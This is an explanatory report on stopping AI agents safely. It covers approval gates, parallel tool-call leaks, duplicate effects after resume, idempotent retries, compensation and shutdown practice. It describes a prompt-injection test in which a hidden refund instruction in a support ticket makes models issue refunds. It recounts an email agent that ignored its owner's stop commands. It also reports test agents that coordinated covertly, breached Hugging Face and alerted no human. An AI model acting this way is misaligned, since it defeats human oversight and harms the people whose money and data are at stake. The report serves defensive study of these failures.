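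Khan next measured how often models request a consequential action in the same reply as a harmless lookup, since frameworks may run such calls in parallel. Each model attempted each of ten tasks 100 times. Among runs in which the model requested the consequential action, GPT-4o combined it with a lookup in 14%, Llama 3.3 70B in 8%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 4% and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 2%. DeepSeek V4 Flash never did so in 975 such runs. The rate depended heavily on the task. GPT-4o combined the calls in 75 of 100 attempts at a cleanup task, but never in a transfer task where Claude often did.

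(The Llama, Gemini and DeepSeek families at first seemed to almost never combine calls. Khan had reached them through OpenRouter, and suspected the connection. With the consequential tool removed, GPT-4o still requested two lookups together in 12 of 15 trials, but the other three models never did in 90. Their low rates were therefore no sign of caution, and Khan retested the three families through other providers.)

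In the live test, Khan used the three tasks most likely to trigger the problem and connected four models to LangGraph. The consequential action leaked in 215 of 1,200 runs, or 18%:

| Model | Leaks in 300 runs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 133 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26 |
| DeepSeek-chat | 0 |

Every reply that combined the two kinds of call led to a leak, but the test almost guaranteed this. Khan's program looked for the combination in the model's reply and used a prepared workflow with the approval request on one branch and the consequential action on another. If the approval had been part of the consequential call, the action should have waited, and only the lookup would have run during the pause. The 18% therefore measures how often these models produce a risky combination on three selected tasks, not how often an action runs without waiting for its own approval.

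Replies that combined a write (an action that changes something) with a lookup were much rarer on tasks that Khan hadn't written. τ-bench is a set of simulated customer-service tasks for a shop and an airline. Across 431 replies with tool calls, GPT-4o and Claude tended to gather information in parallel and then make changes one at a time. None of the 71 replies that requested a write also contained a lookup. GPT-4o requested two or more writes in 9 of its 52 replies with writes, and Claude never did. Two writes together are more dangerous than a write and a lookup, because approving or rejecting one write doesn't hold back the other unless the other has its own gate.

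Some tasks make models request several writes in one reply far more often. Khan gave GPT-4o five jobs that each called for two actions, such as deploying software and notifying the team, and GPT-4o requested both in a single reply in all 500 runs. In τ-bench, though, the reference solutions to 60 of 165 tasks contain at least two writes, and GPT-4o still usually made them one by one.

Khan therefore calls the gap "latent" in everyday use, but an attacker may be able to trigger it. When Khan hid an instruction to issue a refund in a support ticket, GPT-4o requested the refund alongside lookups in 95 of 100 runs, Llama in 19, Claude in 7 and Gemini in none. All 121 refunds went through during the approval pause.

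A developer can also have the agent execute only the first tool call in each reply, as the agent supplied with τ-bench does, so that no second call can run alongside an approval request. This makes the agent slower when it needs several lookups.

### Effects that happen twice

When a LangGraph run resumes after an approval, it restarts the node that asked for approval rather than continuing from the line where it paused. If that node creates a credit note and then asks a manager to confirm it, the customer gets two credit notes.

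LangChain's official *Interrupts* guide acknowledges this and explains how to avoid it. It advises developers to place effects after the approval request or in a separate node. Any effect that has to come first should be idempotent, meaning that repeating it changes nothing. For example, setting a customer's status to "pending" twice is harmless, but adding a log entry twice creates a duplicate. The guide also warns against asking for input in a loop inside one node, because every answer makes the node repeat all its earlier rounds.

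According to a reply in *Pre-interrupt() code re-runs on resume* on LangChain's forum, the restart is intentional, and code in a node has no supported way to check whether it is running for the first time or resuming. Strands Agents, a framework Khan did not test, also reruns the interrupted tool or hook on resume.

LangGraph repeats effects only from the node that requested the pause. In Khan's random workflows, it restarted that node all 1,000 times but never repeated an effect from a node that had already finished. The Microsoft and OpenAI frameworks avoid even this repetition by saving the results of completed work with the paused run, and LlamaIndex avoids it by restoring its progress from saved data. The repeated effects therefore result from LangGraph's design, and developers who have read the guide can work around them.

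### Effects that land after a cancel or timeout

In Khan's tests, whether cancellation stopped a tool depended on how the programmer wrote it. In Python, an asynchronous tool, which regularly returns control to the framework, stopped cleanly in all three frameworks tested. The same tool continued after cancellation when it ran on a worker thread (a separate line of execution within the program), because Python has no safe way to end a thread from outside. In LangGraph.js, even asynchronous tools continued, because JavaScript can't interrupt a promise, the object it usually uses to represent unfinished work.

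A person who presses Cancel can't see which kind of tool is running. If a payment tool is running on a thread, the screen shows the run as cancelled, but the payment still goes through a few seconds later.

The frameworks handle timeouts differently. LlamaIndex met the condition. OpenAI's framework doesn't allow a timeout on a tool it can't interrupt, so the developer gets an error before the agent runs. CrewAI reports the timeout only after the late work has finished and taken effect. No effects occur after the report, but the deadline doesn't prevent the late effect or let the waiting program continue. LangGraph and Microsoft's framework had no timeout for a whole run, so Khan imposed a deadline from the surrounding program. Late effects still occurred, but those two results concern a common workaround, not a control the frameworks supplied.

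Joshi has a longer list of what a stop should guarantee. The harness should start no new tools or model requests, stop the agent's helpers, and withdraw any open approval request. Otherwise somebody may click "Allow" on a request left on the screen and run the action in a stopped task. Joshi reports tests for these guarantees but lists another as open, which is that the harness should later tell the model only what is true. A harness would break this guarantee if it closed an approval request because the user pressed Stop and then told the model that the user denied the action. Since these faults depend on exact timing, he recommends stopping the agent thirty times while an approval request is open.

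### What Temporal fixes

A developer could instead run the agent on a durable-execution engine, which records each finished piece of work so that a program can continue after a crash. Khan repeated the tests on the well-known engine Temporal (server version 1.31.2). Temporal calls a piece of work, such as a payment, an activity.

Temporal fully prevented repeated effects. When a workflow resumes, Temporal returns the recorded result of each completed activity instead of running it again. Khan shut down the program executing the workflow, delivered the approval and started a fresh copy that had to work through the whole history, and the effect still happened exactly once.

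Parallel actions were no safer in Temporal than in the agent frameworks. While one branch waited for a decision, an activity in a parallel branch took effect, and a later rejection didn't undo it. Khan doesn't count this as a broken promise, because nothing in Temporal's documentation implies that waiting in one branch pauses the others.

In Temporal, whether a cancelled activity stops depends on heartbeats, because activities also receive cancellations through them. When Khan ran a blocking activity without heartbeats, it completed its effect after the calling program had received the cancellation. The same activity with heartbeats detected the cancellation and did not carry out the effect.

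Heartbeats let a tool on a thread stop itself, although nothing outside can stop it. But the tool can respond to a cancellation only at its next heartbeat, so if it sends one every ten seconds, it may keep acting for nearly ten seconds after the cancellation. It should therefore send a heartbeat immediately before each effect, though a cancellation can still arrive after that heartbeat, too late to prevent the effect.

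Timeouts did not prevent late effects. An activity that ran past its deadline still took effect after the caller had received the timeout, and Temporal's log recorded that the activity finished. Khan had switched off automatic retries so that they couldn't repeat effects. With retries on, a late refund might go out twice.

### Reports from users

To find out whether these failures happen outside the laboratory, Khan searched the frameworks' public bug trackers and counted 13 direct reports across LangGraph, LangGraph.js and LlamaIndex. Six concern work repeated when a run resumes, five parallel approval requests, and two cancellation.

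The reports on repetition and cancellation support the probe results well. One user's run restarted from the beginning when it should have resumed. In another case, part of a LlamaIndex workflow ran to completion after the run was cancelled or timed out, although Khan's timeout probe detected no fault in that framework.

The evidence for the parallel leak is weaker. None of the five reports describes an action that happened while somebody was deciding whether to allow it. They show that LangGraph had trouble keeping track of several approval requests at once. *ToolNode doesn't collect all interrupts from parallel tool execution*, a similar report by jamesheavey, describes requests that LangGraph fails to pass on when several tools issue them in parallel. Khan plausibly suggests that people may not notice a leak or may blame the tool for it, but there is still no confirmed case of the parallel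 leak from ordinary use.

Thirteen reports also can't show how common the failures are, because Khan doesn't know how many runs took place and most of the reports come from the framework with the largest public tracker. Some users were unsure how to stop an agent. In *How can I implement the ability to interrupt and resume execution*, a LangGraph user describes stopping runs with Python's own cancellation mechanism and then finding gaps in the saved conversation.

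### A gate outside the framework

Khan's proposed repair is SoundGate, a separate program that every effect has to pass. A short wrapper around each tool, 22 lines long in Python, contacts the gate before the tool acts. It sends the run's identity, a key that names the effect, such as "refund for order 1234", and whether the effect needs approval. The gate then applies these rules in order:

1. If somebody has cancelled the run, refuse the effect.
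2. If the gate has already released the same effect in this run, refuse it as a duplicate.
3. If a person has rejected the effect, refuse it.
4. If the effect needs approval, hold it until a person decides.
5. Otherwise, release it.

In the refund example, the payment branch still runs during the pause, but its wrapper has to check the gate before sending money. The gate holds the payment, the manager rejects it, and the $200 is not sent. The first rule blocks the payment tool if it is on a thread that survives a cancellation, and the second blocks a duplicate payment if LangGraph restarts the node after an approval.

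Part of this protection comes from attaching the approval to the payment itself. A developer can do the same in LangGraph by calling the interrupt function inside the payment tool, just before it pays. LangChain gives an example of this with a tool that sends email. SoundGate adds protection against duplicates and late effects, and this protection works the same way in every framework.

In Khan's tests, the gate blocked every failure the probes had found, and none of the 1,200 live runs with the gate in place leaked. The gate also released all 20 writes in a small set of τ-bench shop tasks, typically delaying each by about one millisecond. Every write in that test was approved immediately, so the test shows that the gate doesn't block legitimate work, but not how the agent copes when a person takes an hour to answer.

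The gate depends on well-chosen keys. If a tool generates a new key for each attempt, the gate can't detect a duplicate. If two different refunds share a key, the gate blocks the second one. An effect could wait indefinitely for a decision, so Khan added a watchdog that rejects it after a set time. The rejection stands even if an approval arrives later.

A gate can't stop an effect it has already released. If the manager approves a payment and then presses Stop, the payment may still go through. The gate also doesn't unblock a program waiting for a hung tool.

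### Does the gate have to be external?

Khan supports the design with an argument about what can happen when an approval request and an effect share a step. It assumes that parallel branches can complete their effects independently and that an approval request suspends only its own branch. In that case, either something delays the effect until the person decides, or nothing does:

- If nothing delays it, the effect leaks.
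- If the framework's own schedule delays it, branches with effects have to wait for the approval and no longer run in parallel.
- If a separate component delays it, that component has to check each effect against the person's decision, as SoundGate does.

The argument is valid, but the third case covers every other way of delaying an effect. As Khan acknowledges, that includes a component built into the framework, so it doesn't follow that the gate has to be external. The reason to use an external gate is practical, since a team that uses several frameworks can add one gate to all of them without waiting for each project to release a fix.

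The second option may also be better than Khan implies, because a framework could run lookups in parallel and delay only the writes. This would rarely slow down GPT-4o and Claude, which mostly made their writes one at a time in τ-bench.

### Keeping every effect behind the gate

Khan's guarantees hold only if no effect can bypass the gate. If a developer forgets to wrap one tool, that tool bypasses the gate, possibly without anyone noticing. Finding every unwrapped tool in a large codebase is probably the hardest part of the installation, and Khan calls it the real burden.

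Khan addresses this by having Linux block a tool's network connections to anything except the gate. An unwrapped tool then fails with an error the first time it tries to act. Other Linux restrictions can limit which files a tool writes. Khan tested both kinds of restriction, but the framework tests under network blocking used scripted agents without external services. In a real deployment, a tool that can reach only the gate can't reach the bank, so something on the other side of the gate would have to make the released payment.

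Khan also proved mathematically that a model of the gate follows its rules, and compared the model with the actual program over 12 million random operations. This work uncovered two errors that earlier testing had missed, one of which could release the same effect twice. It gives good reason to trust the gate's decisions, but it can't show that every tool uses the gate.

### How much the findings establish

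The probe results are the strongest part of the study because the probes are simple and repeatable, and Khan supplies the scripts and raw logs. LangChain's guide confirms the repeated effects, and the forum reply to gui independently describes the mechanism behind the parallel leak. But the study is a preprint by one author, who chose the conditions, wrote the tests and built the product that passes them. SoundGate had no leaks, which shows that it fixes the failures it was designed for, but another team might think of failures that neither the probes nor the gate covers.

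The claim that frameworks break a contract is also disputable, because the contract is only implied. LangChain's guide says that an interrupt will "pause graph execution", which a developer could easily take to mean that everything stops, but it doesn't say that parallel branches stop. It explains how to respond when several branches each request approval, but not what happens when one branch requests approval while another acts. Khan leaves it to the maintainers to decide whether the behaviour is a bug. For developers who don't need a new gate, a sentence in the guide explaining the behaviour would be an easy fix.

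By July 2026, LangGraph's maintainers had fixed three related bugs in the handling of parallel approval requests and improved the handling of single ones, but a more general fix remained an open request. Khan had also reported that a crash at the wrong moment could make LangGraph repeat a finished node on one computer but not on another. Several other developers reproduced the duplicated effect, and three proposed code changes would prevent it.

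Later releases have not removed the main limitations. Zhan, Forough and colleagues (2026), in *Airlock*, reviewed the stop controls in newer versions of several frameworks:

| Framework and version | Control before an effect | What a stop does to work in progress |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph 1.2.16 | Pauses before, inside or after a node | Stops the process that executes the run, though a tool call may already have started |
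| OpenAI Agents SDK 0.24.0 | Tool approval and checks on a tool's input | Cancels asynchronous tools the next time they hand back control, but does not stop synchronous ones |
| CrewAI 1.15.28 | A hook that runs before each tool call | Offers no stop or cancel function, only limits on time and iterations |

The CrewAI entry qualifies Khan's finding that the framework has no control before a tool call, because a developer can use the hook to block a payment. However, some errors inside the hook let the call go ahead. CrewAI's built-in human review still comes after the tool has run.

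Zhan and colleagues also tested the controls of LangGraph and A2A, a protocol for communication between agents, in cases where one agent had passed bad data to others. Each control either contained at most a third of the faults or kept at most 16% of the healthy work without redoing it. They compared these controls with their own product, so they have an interest similar to Khan's. Their summary of the newer versions comes from documentation and released code, not from rerunning Khan's probes. A team that uses one of these frameworks should run the probes on its own version, with its own tools, before relying on the Stop button to stop payments.

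## What must be done after a stop before work resumes?

Suppose an agent pays a firm's suppliers, and someone presses Stop just after it has asked the bank to transfer $900 for invoice 2291. The model has received no result. The request may never have left the firm's computer, or the bank may already have paid. A blind retry, which repeats the call without finding out what happened, is often the wrong response:

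| What happened | Blind retry | Retry with an idempotency key |
|---|---|---|
| The request never left the computer | Pays once | Pays once |
| The bank paid, and its reply reached the harness's log | Pays twice, although the log shows the payment | Returns the first result |
| The bank paid, but its reply never arrived | Pays twice | Returns the first result |
| The bank has the request but has not acted on it yet | May pay twice | Pays once |

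Unless the reply is in the log, the harness can't tell these cases apart, because all it has is a call without a result.

### Making a retry safe

An idempotency key is an identifier that lets the receiver discard repeated requests. The harness attaches a key such as "pay-invoice-2291" to the transfer, and the bank stores it with the payment. If the same key arrives again, the bank returns the original result without paying again. The bank has to save the key and the payment in a single step, since a crash between the two could still cause a second payment. It also has to keep the key until the run resumes. If it deletes keys after a day, a run that stops on Friday and resumes on Monday is not protected against paying twice.

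Asking the bank whether it has paid is less reliable. The bank may find no payment because the original request is still queued, and a retry without a key would then pay twice. If the bank doesn't support keys, the firm has to wait until the original request can no longer go through, then search the account for the invoice number.

This protection fails if the agent changes the key. In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Code with the model Qwen3-32B and a simulated bank that rejected repeated reference numbers. The harness saved a checkpoint, a copy of the agent's state, just before each transfer and restored it after the agent had paid. The agent then paid again in all ten trials, because the model wrote a new reference number each time and the bank treated the request as new. In ten trials without a restore, the agent never paid twice.

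A conventional program would normally send the same request again, but a language model may not, even on its most predictable setting, because small rounding differences in the hardware can change its output. The ten trials involved one model and simulated services, so they don't show how often this happens in practice. But an attacker could exploit it. Zheng and colleagues describe a payee who also runs a receipt service the agent uses. The payee crashes the agent after each payment by returning a malformed receipt, then gets paid again when the harness restores the agent.

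The harness should therefore create the key itself from something that identifies the debt, and store the key where a restore can't erase it. An invoice number works better than the amount and recipient, which would be the same for two different months' rent.

Zheng and colleagues propose a different safeguard: a small language model checks each call made after a restore against a log of earlier effects. If the call has the same purpose as an earlier one, the agent gets the recorded result. If the recipient or amount has changed, the safeguard blocks the call until someone explicitly starts a new branch of work. They have not built the safeguard, and they acknowledge that the model could make mistakes in the comparison.

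### What the log has to record

Recovery depends on what the harness logged before the stop. Under Joshi's rule, the harness logs each call that has side effects before starting the tool, and logs each result before showing it. If the harness logged a payment only afterwards, a crash in between would leave a completed payment with no record. Under Joshi's rule, the worst case is an entry for a payment that never started, which only leads to an unnecessary check.

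| What the log contains | What the harness should tell the model |
|---|---|
| A start and a result | The result |
| A start but no result | "Outcome unknown, check before repeating" |
| The model's request but no start | "Not run" |

Joshi tested this by killing his own harness four seconds into a 30-second command and then resuming the session. In all three runs, the log contained the call, and the harness prompted the model to check the outcome. The "not run" rule failed because after a crash the harness also marks calls that never started as unknown. This mistake is safer because it leads to an extra check rather than a second payment.

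The harness handled a deliberate stop less well. When Joshi sent an interrupt from the keyboard four seconds into a 30-second command, the harness immediately reported "aborted before completion", but in all three runs the command kept running and completed its side effect. A model acting on this report might repeat the side effect. The harness should report the outcome as unknown until it has confirmed what happened, even if it has killed the process, because the side effect may have happened just before the kill.

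The log in Joshi's harness can survive the program being killed but may not survive a power failure, because the harness passes each entry to the operating system without waiting for the disk to store it. For payments, the short wait for the disk is probably worthwhile.

### What can outlive the run

Nobody can determine the outcome of a command that is still running. Joshi saw other harnesses leave a tool running after a crash, so a call finished after they had reported it as interrupted. In 15 of 88 runs of his own harness, processes started by tools were still running one second after the harness exited. He did not measure how long they lasted.

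| Leftover | What it can still do | What to do before a restart |
|---|---|---|
| Background command | Change files or hold a network port | End it, or record that it should continue |
| Helper agent | Call tools and start commands of its own | Stop it and everything it started |
| Scheduled job | Start the same work again overnight | Look for jobs the run created and disable them |
| Live credential | Let a surviving process log in | Revoke it at the service that issued it |
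| File lock | Block the next run | Remove it once its owner has exited |
| Queued message | Start new work as soon as the harness returns | Read it before delivering it |

A list of running processes won't show a scheduled job or a credential. If a lock contains its owner's process number and start time, the harness can check whether that process still exists. The start time matters because operating systems reuse process numbers.

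Restoring a checkpoint can also bring back an approval that the agent has already used. In an example from Zheng and colleagues, a manager approves the deletion of one customer's data, and the agent carries it out. A dishonest employee then rewinds the agent to the moment after the approval and has it delete another customer's data. In their test, the attack worked in both attempts when the server checked only that the approval was genuine. The server rejected every attempt when it also kept a list of used approvals.

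### What to keep for diagnosis

Cleaning up can destroy the evidence of what went wrong. Before anyone restores files or deletes the old session, they should copy the log and transcript and record the model and harness versions, the agent's permissions, and the time and reason for the stop. A list of running processes and their network connections is also useful, but it has to be made before the harness kills those processes. If the agent is still doing harm, they should stop it before collecting any of this evidence.

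The firm also needs the bank's own record of the transfer. The copies may contain passwords or customer data from a tool's output. Whoever stores the copies should restrict access and remove passwords that the diagnosis doesn't need.

### Offsetting effects that have already happened

If the bank paid the wrong supplier, the firm needs compensation, which is an action that offsets a completed effect. The idea comes from databases. A long transaction can block other users for hours if it locks everything it touches until it ends. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, proposed splitting such a transaction into a series of smaller ones, which they called a saga. Each small transaction *T* takes effect when it finishes and has a compensating transaction *C* that can offset it later. The system guarantees one of two sequences:

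- **The saga completes:** *T*₁, *T*₂, …, *T*ₙ
- **The saga stops after step *j*:** *T*₁, *T*₂, …, *T*ⱼ, *C*ⱼ, …, *C*₂, *C*₁

For example, if a customer wants five airline seats and the system crashes after booking three, it cancels those three. It undoes steps in reverse order because later steps may depend on earlier ones. An agent that has opened an account and moved money into it, for instance, has to move the money out before it closes the account.

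The system logs which compensating transaction belongs to each step so that it can continue after another crash. It deals with the interrupted step first. In a database, it can cancel that step, but an agent's harness can't cancel a transfer at a bank. The firm therefore has to find out whether the transfer went through before it compensates, because if it requests a refund for a payment that was never made, it may receive money it isn't owed.

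Compensation offsets an action without returning the system to its earlier state. As Garcia-Molina and Salem point out, cancelling a seat must subtract one from the current number of bookings, because restoring the old number would erase bookings other customers have made since. The system also doesn't notify anyone who saw the original result. If an agent emails a payment reminder to a customer who has already paid, it can send an apology, but the customer may have paid again after reading the reminder.

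The compensating action can also fail, for example if the supplier refuses a refund. Garcia-Molina and Salem suggest preparing an alternative method or having a person fix the problem. They call human intervention inelegant but practical, partly because an unfinished saga holds no locks while it waits.

Finishing the work, called forward recovery, is sometimes better than undoing it. Suppose someone stops the agent after it has sent 23 of 40 correct reminders. Sending 23 apologies would make things worse. The agent should send the other 17, provided the log shows which customers have already received a reminder.

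### Compensation and rollback for agents

Several recent systems adapt these ideas to agents, whose steps nobody knows in advance. In *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026), developers pair each action with a compensating action that undoes it. When a task can't recover, the system reads its log and runs the compensating actions in reverse order, without using the model to decide how to undo the work. *POLAR* (2026) describes SagaLLM, which instead has a language model write the compensating actions when it plans the workflow. Fixed pairs are more predictable, but developers have to define one for every tool.

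Permissions can interfere with either method. If the firm revokes all the agent's credentials after a stop, the agent can no longer cancel its own bookings. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes that a rule that permits an action should also permit its compensation. A safe arrangement might be a separate credential that can cancel bookings but not make them. The paper also warns that compensation is harder when several agents act on the same data, because undoing one agent's work may affect another's.

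Rollback restores a saved state instead of running an offsetting action. It suits files and other data on machines the operator controls. The harness should restore the conversation and the files together, as *AgentRewind* (2026) does. Otherwise, the model may act as if a file still contains changes that the rollback removed. Rollback doesn't change outside records such as a bank's, however, and the restored agent may no longer have a record of a payment it made. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study of checkpoints and rollback in five frameworks. The study demonstrated double payment, unauthorised forwarding of email and a way around malware checks.

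*Cordon* (2026) collects an agent's tool calls in a transaction and holds back their effects until the task passes its checks, so a stop before their release should leave less to repair. But once an effect has reached an outside service, Cordon can only record the information someone needs to investigate the effect or compensate for it.

### What to tell the model

When a model resumes from an old conversation, its context may not show that anyone stopped it. For the payment agent, a restart note might record that a manager stopped the run because an amount looked wrong, that transfers 1 to 11 went through, that the outcome of transfer 12 is unknown, and that transfers 13 to 20 did not run. These facts should come from the log and the bank, because the conversation doesn't include what happened after the model's last message. Joshi warns that a harness can lose its list of changed files after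 a summary and a restart, so the model may have no record of which files it has edited.

A restored agent also needs to know what went wrong before the stop, because otherwise it is likely to make the same mistake again. In *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026), an agent can request a rollback if it gives a concrete reason, and it then returns to the earlier state with a lesson about what went wrong.

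But a note is only a request, and some models readily ignored requests in Munirathinam's tests. So the harness should block transfer 12 until someone has determined its outcome. Joshi found that some harnesses even blocked all new messages until the person had acknowledged the interrupted run.

### When to restart

If a run only reads data, the harness can usually restart it automatically. Before a run with effects resumes, these conditions should hold:

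1. Nothing left over from the old run can act without the operator's knowledge.
2. Someone has established the outcome of every call with effects, or the harness can retry it safely under its original key.
3. Someone has compensated for the wrong effects, or decided to leave them, and the agent knows which unfinished work to complete.
4. Someone has dealt with the cause of the stop, for example by correcting the instruction or removing a tool.
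5. The agent has new credentials with no more access than the remaining work needs, and old approvals no longer work.
6. If a person stopped the run, a person with authority over the work has agreed to resume it.

An automatic restart can easily break the last condition. Joshi warns that after a deliberate stop, a harness may keep a marker meant for crash recovery. The next time the harness starts, it finds the marker and continues the work that the person stopped. The harness should save a deliberate stop as a separate state that only a person can clear.

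Automatic restarts also need a limit. Joshi's harness stops restarting its engine after three exits in a row and shows the last error. For a payment agent, even that limit may be too high, because each restart could send another transfer before the next crash.

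## Who stops runaway agents in practice, and what does the law require?

Claude Code is Anthropic's own product, so Anthropic can follow whole sessions and count how often users interrupt the agent. Its *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives figures for late 2025 and early 2026. These figures cover ordinary use, where most interruptions are routine. Evidence about emergencies comes mainly from a few well-documented incidents.

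### How often users interrupt

In its study, Anthropic calls each run a "turn", which lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. New users, with about ten sessions behind them, interrupted 5% of runs, while more experienced users interrupted about 9%.

Experienced users also approved fewer actions by hand. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code act without any approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions users did so in over 40%. Anthropic's explanation is that new users check each action before it runs and so rarely need to interrupt, whereas experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

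Anthropic had Claude sort a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. In 17% of cases, Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much. Other users had received enough help, wanted to take the next step themselves, or had changed their requirements. If experienced users, who interrupt 9% of runs, do so for the same reasons in the same proportions as other users, they stop about 1.5% of runs (0.09 × 0.17) because the agent is slow, hanging or doing too much.

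Claude also stopped by itself to ask questions, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. This helps only when the model recognises that it is unsure, so it does not catch mistakes the model hasn't noticed, such as a misread column in the list of invoices.

These figures don't show whether people interrupt when they should. Interrupting to add a detail counts the same as interrupting to prevent a disaster, and a harmful run that nobody noticed counts as uninterrupted. Experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. The sessions were all interactive, so they exclude runs that start overnight with nobody watching. Nearly all of them involved software, where mistakes are fairly easy to test for. Anthropic couldn't read the sessions for privacy reasons, so it relied on Claude to classify why users interrupted.

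Anthropic can see only individual tool calls from agents that other companies have built on its models. In a sample of nearly a million calls, Claude classified 73% as involving a person in some way and 0.8% as irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. People were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. These figures for human involvement are probably too high, because Claude sometimes identified a person's involvement where there was none.

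### Whether people notice in time

Half of all Claude Code runs ended within about 45 seconds. In the deletion example, a person needed 60 seconds just to read an alert and decide, so many runs end before anyone could react. One run in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes in early January 2026; about three months earlier, that threshold was under 25 minutes. Nobody can be expected to watch a screen for that long, so a supervisor needs an alert for such runs.

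Asking users to approve every step doesn't guarantee that they pay attention. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people click "approve" so often that they stop looking closely at what they are approving. Users can avoid the prompts by confining the agent to a sandbox, which takes effort to set up, or by switching the prompts off, which Anthropic calls unsafe in most situations.

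People may not press a stop button even when they see an emergency. Perez describes how a man fell at the bottom of an escalator at a station in Somerville, Massachusetts, in February 2026, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button beside them. A transit employee finally stopped the escalator, and the man died ten days later. The danger was visible, and anyone was allowed to press the button. Someone supervising an agent often has a harder decision, because the harm is less obvious and a mistaken stop may waste hours of work.

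### An email agent that ignored its owner's messages

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of AI safety research at Meta, was using the personal assistant OpenClaw on her email. She had told it to confirm with her before acting. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), Yue said that the agent lost this instruction during compaction, when the harness shortened the conversation. She repeatedly told the agent to stop, but it didn't. In a post that Fortune (2026) quotes, she wrote that she couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to her Mac mini "like I was defusing a bomb". She then ended the agent on that computer.

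The accounts differ on how many emails the agent deleted, if any. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), a summary marked as AI-generated, reports that the agent deleted hundreds. The AI Incident Database describes only an attempt to delete them. Yue's post describes the agent deleting her inbox, so it probably did delete some emails, but the number is uncertain.

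Yue's messages were only requests, like the halt notices in Munirathinam's tests. Ending the program forced the agent to stop, but she could do that only because she was near the machine. Otherwise, the agent could have kept deleting. A button on her phone that ended the program would have let her stop it remotely. An approval gate in the harness would have been better still, because compaction can't remove a rule kept outside the conversation.

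### The intrusion that Hugging Face stopped first

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the harmful activity came from agents working on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit flaws in software. They were supposed to work separately but shared information on an improvised message board. According to the investigators' findings, which Casar (2026), a member of Congress, summarises in a letter to OpenAI, roughly 1,200 agents coordinated through the board, about 700 took part in the attack, and none alerted a human. Some agents refused to take part, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), but the others carried on.

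People stopped parts of this activity at several points over a month:

| Date in 2026 | What people stopped | What continued |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June, after an alert at OpenAI | Nothing | The evaluation |
| 5 July, after a second alert at OpenAI | A compromised server and the agents' credentials | Evaluations, which resumed on 7 July |
| Mid-July, after Hugging Face detected the intrusion | The agents' access to Hugging Face | The agents' activity at OpenAI |
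| 19–20 July, after a third alert at OpenAI | Active ExploitGym runs, then the whole evaluation | Other work with the same family of models |
| 23–25 July | All known work with that family, and with models derived from the main one | One overlooked version |
| 29 July | The overlooked version | Nothing that OpenAI has reported |

Hugging Face detected the intrusion with software that uses language models to sort security alerts. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and revoked the stolen credentials. Tom's Hardware, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it. When the company disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, it still didn't know whose agents were responsible.

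The agents had spread through Hugging Face's systems over a weekend. The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. It also lost time trying to analyse the attack with commercial models, whose safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. It switched to an open model on its own machines and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. It advises other companies to have such a model ready before an incident.

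Hugging Face could block the agents but could not end their runs, which were on OpenAI's computers. From 13 to 19 July, the agents turned back to OpenAI's networks. OpenAI received an alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July and began stopping the ExploitGym runs that day. According to the timeline in OpenAI's technical report, an agent created an administrator account at 16:48, so harmful actions continued for at least 4 hours and 45 minutes after the alert.

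OpenAI could have stopped the evaluation much earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that responders traced the 27 June alert to agents using the message board to move through the network. The on-call staff decided that the evaluation didn't need to stop. In late May, a different team had seen an agent use a message board and reach the internet. But the leaders who handled the incident on 5 July didn't understand why the board mattered, so they repaired the server and let the evaluations resume.

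OpenAI already had monitors that read the models' written reasoning, but they were not running on these evaluations. The company has since estimated that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is a favourable test, because OpenAI improved the monitors using what it learned from the incident. An earlier alert would also have helped only if the staff had then stopped the runs, which they did not do on 27 June.

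Many of the runs also had no natural end. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. Agents had often found the answer days earlier but kept working because they wrongly believed the grader also checked how they had found it. OpenAI traces most of the activity to agents that used very large amounts of reasoning, so a cap on effort per task would probably have ended many of these runs even if nobody had noticed the intrusion. OpenAI now plans to reward models for stopping safely when a task is broken or impossible.

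### OpenAI's planned shutdown controls

OpenAI's monitors should now notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and the most severe alerts page them at any hour. If the staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. On 27 June, the evaluation continued because the responders saw no need to stop it, but under the new rule they would have been expected to pause it unless they could show that the alert was false.

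The rule is still slow for a fast agent. If both steps take the full 30 minutes, the agent has an hour before the pause. It would delete 7,200 records in that time at the pace in the deletion example. Pausing first would avoid most of this loss but would interrupt legitimate work more often.

OpenAI is also working on a watchdog that would end evaluations automatically if paged staff don't respond within "a short period of time". It has not given an exact limit. It is also developing a tool to find and halt evaluations across the company by workload, agent or type of evaluation. This tool might have shortened the search that lasted until 29 July, but it would cover only evaluations, and OpenAI also had to stop training and other uses of the models. The company's long-term goal is fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems.

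OpenAI also wrote to the House Democrats Greg Casar and Doris Matsui about this work, telling them that its engineers were developing "automated shutdown capabilities", according to Reuters' *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says* (2026). Casar, who dates the letter to 31 August, called it insufficient because OpenAI had not supplied the logs he requested.

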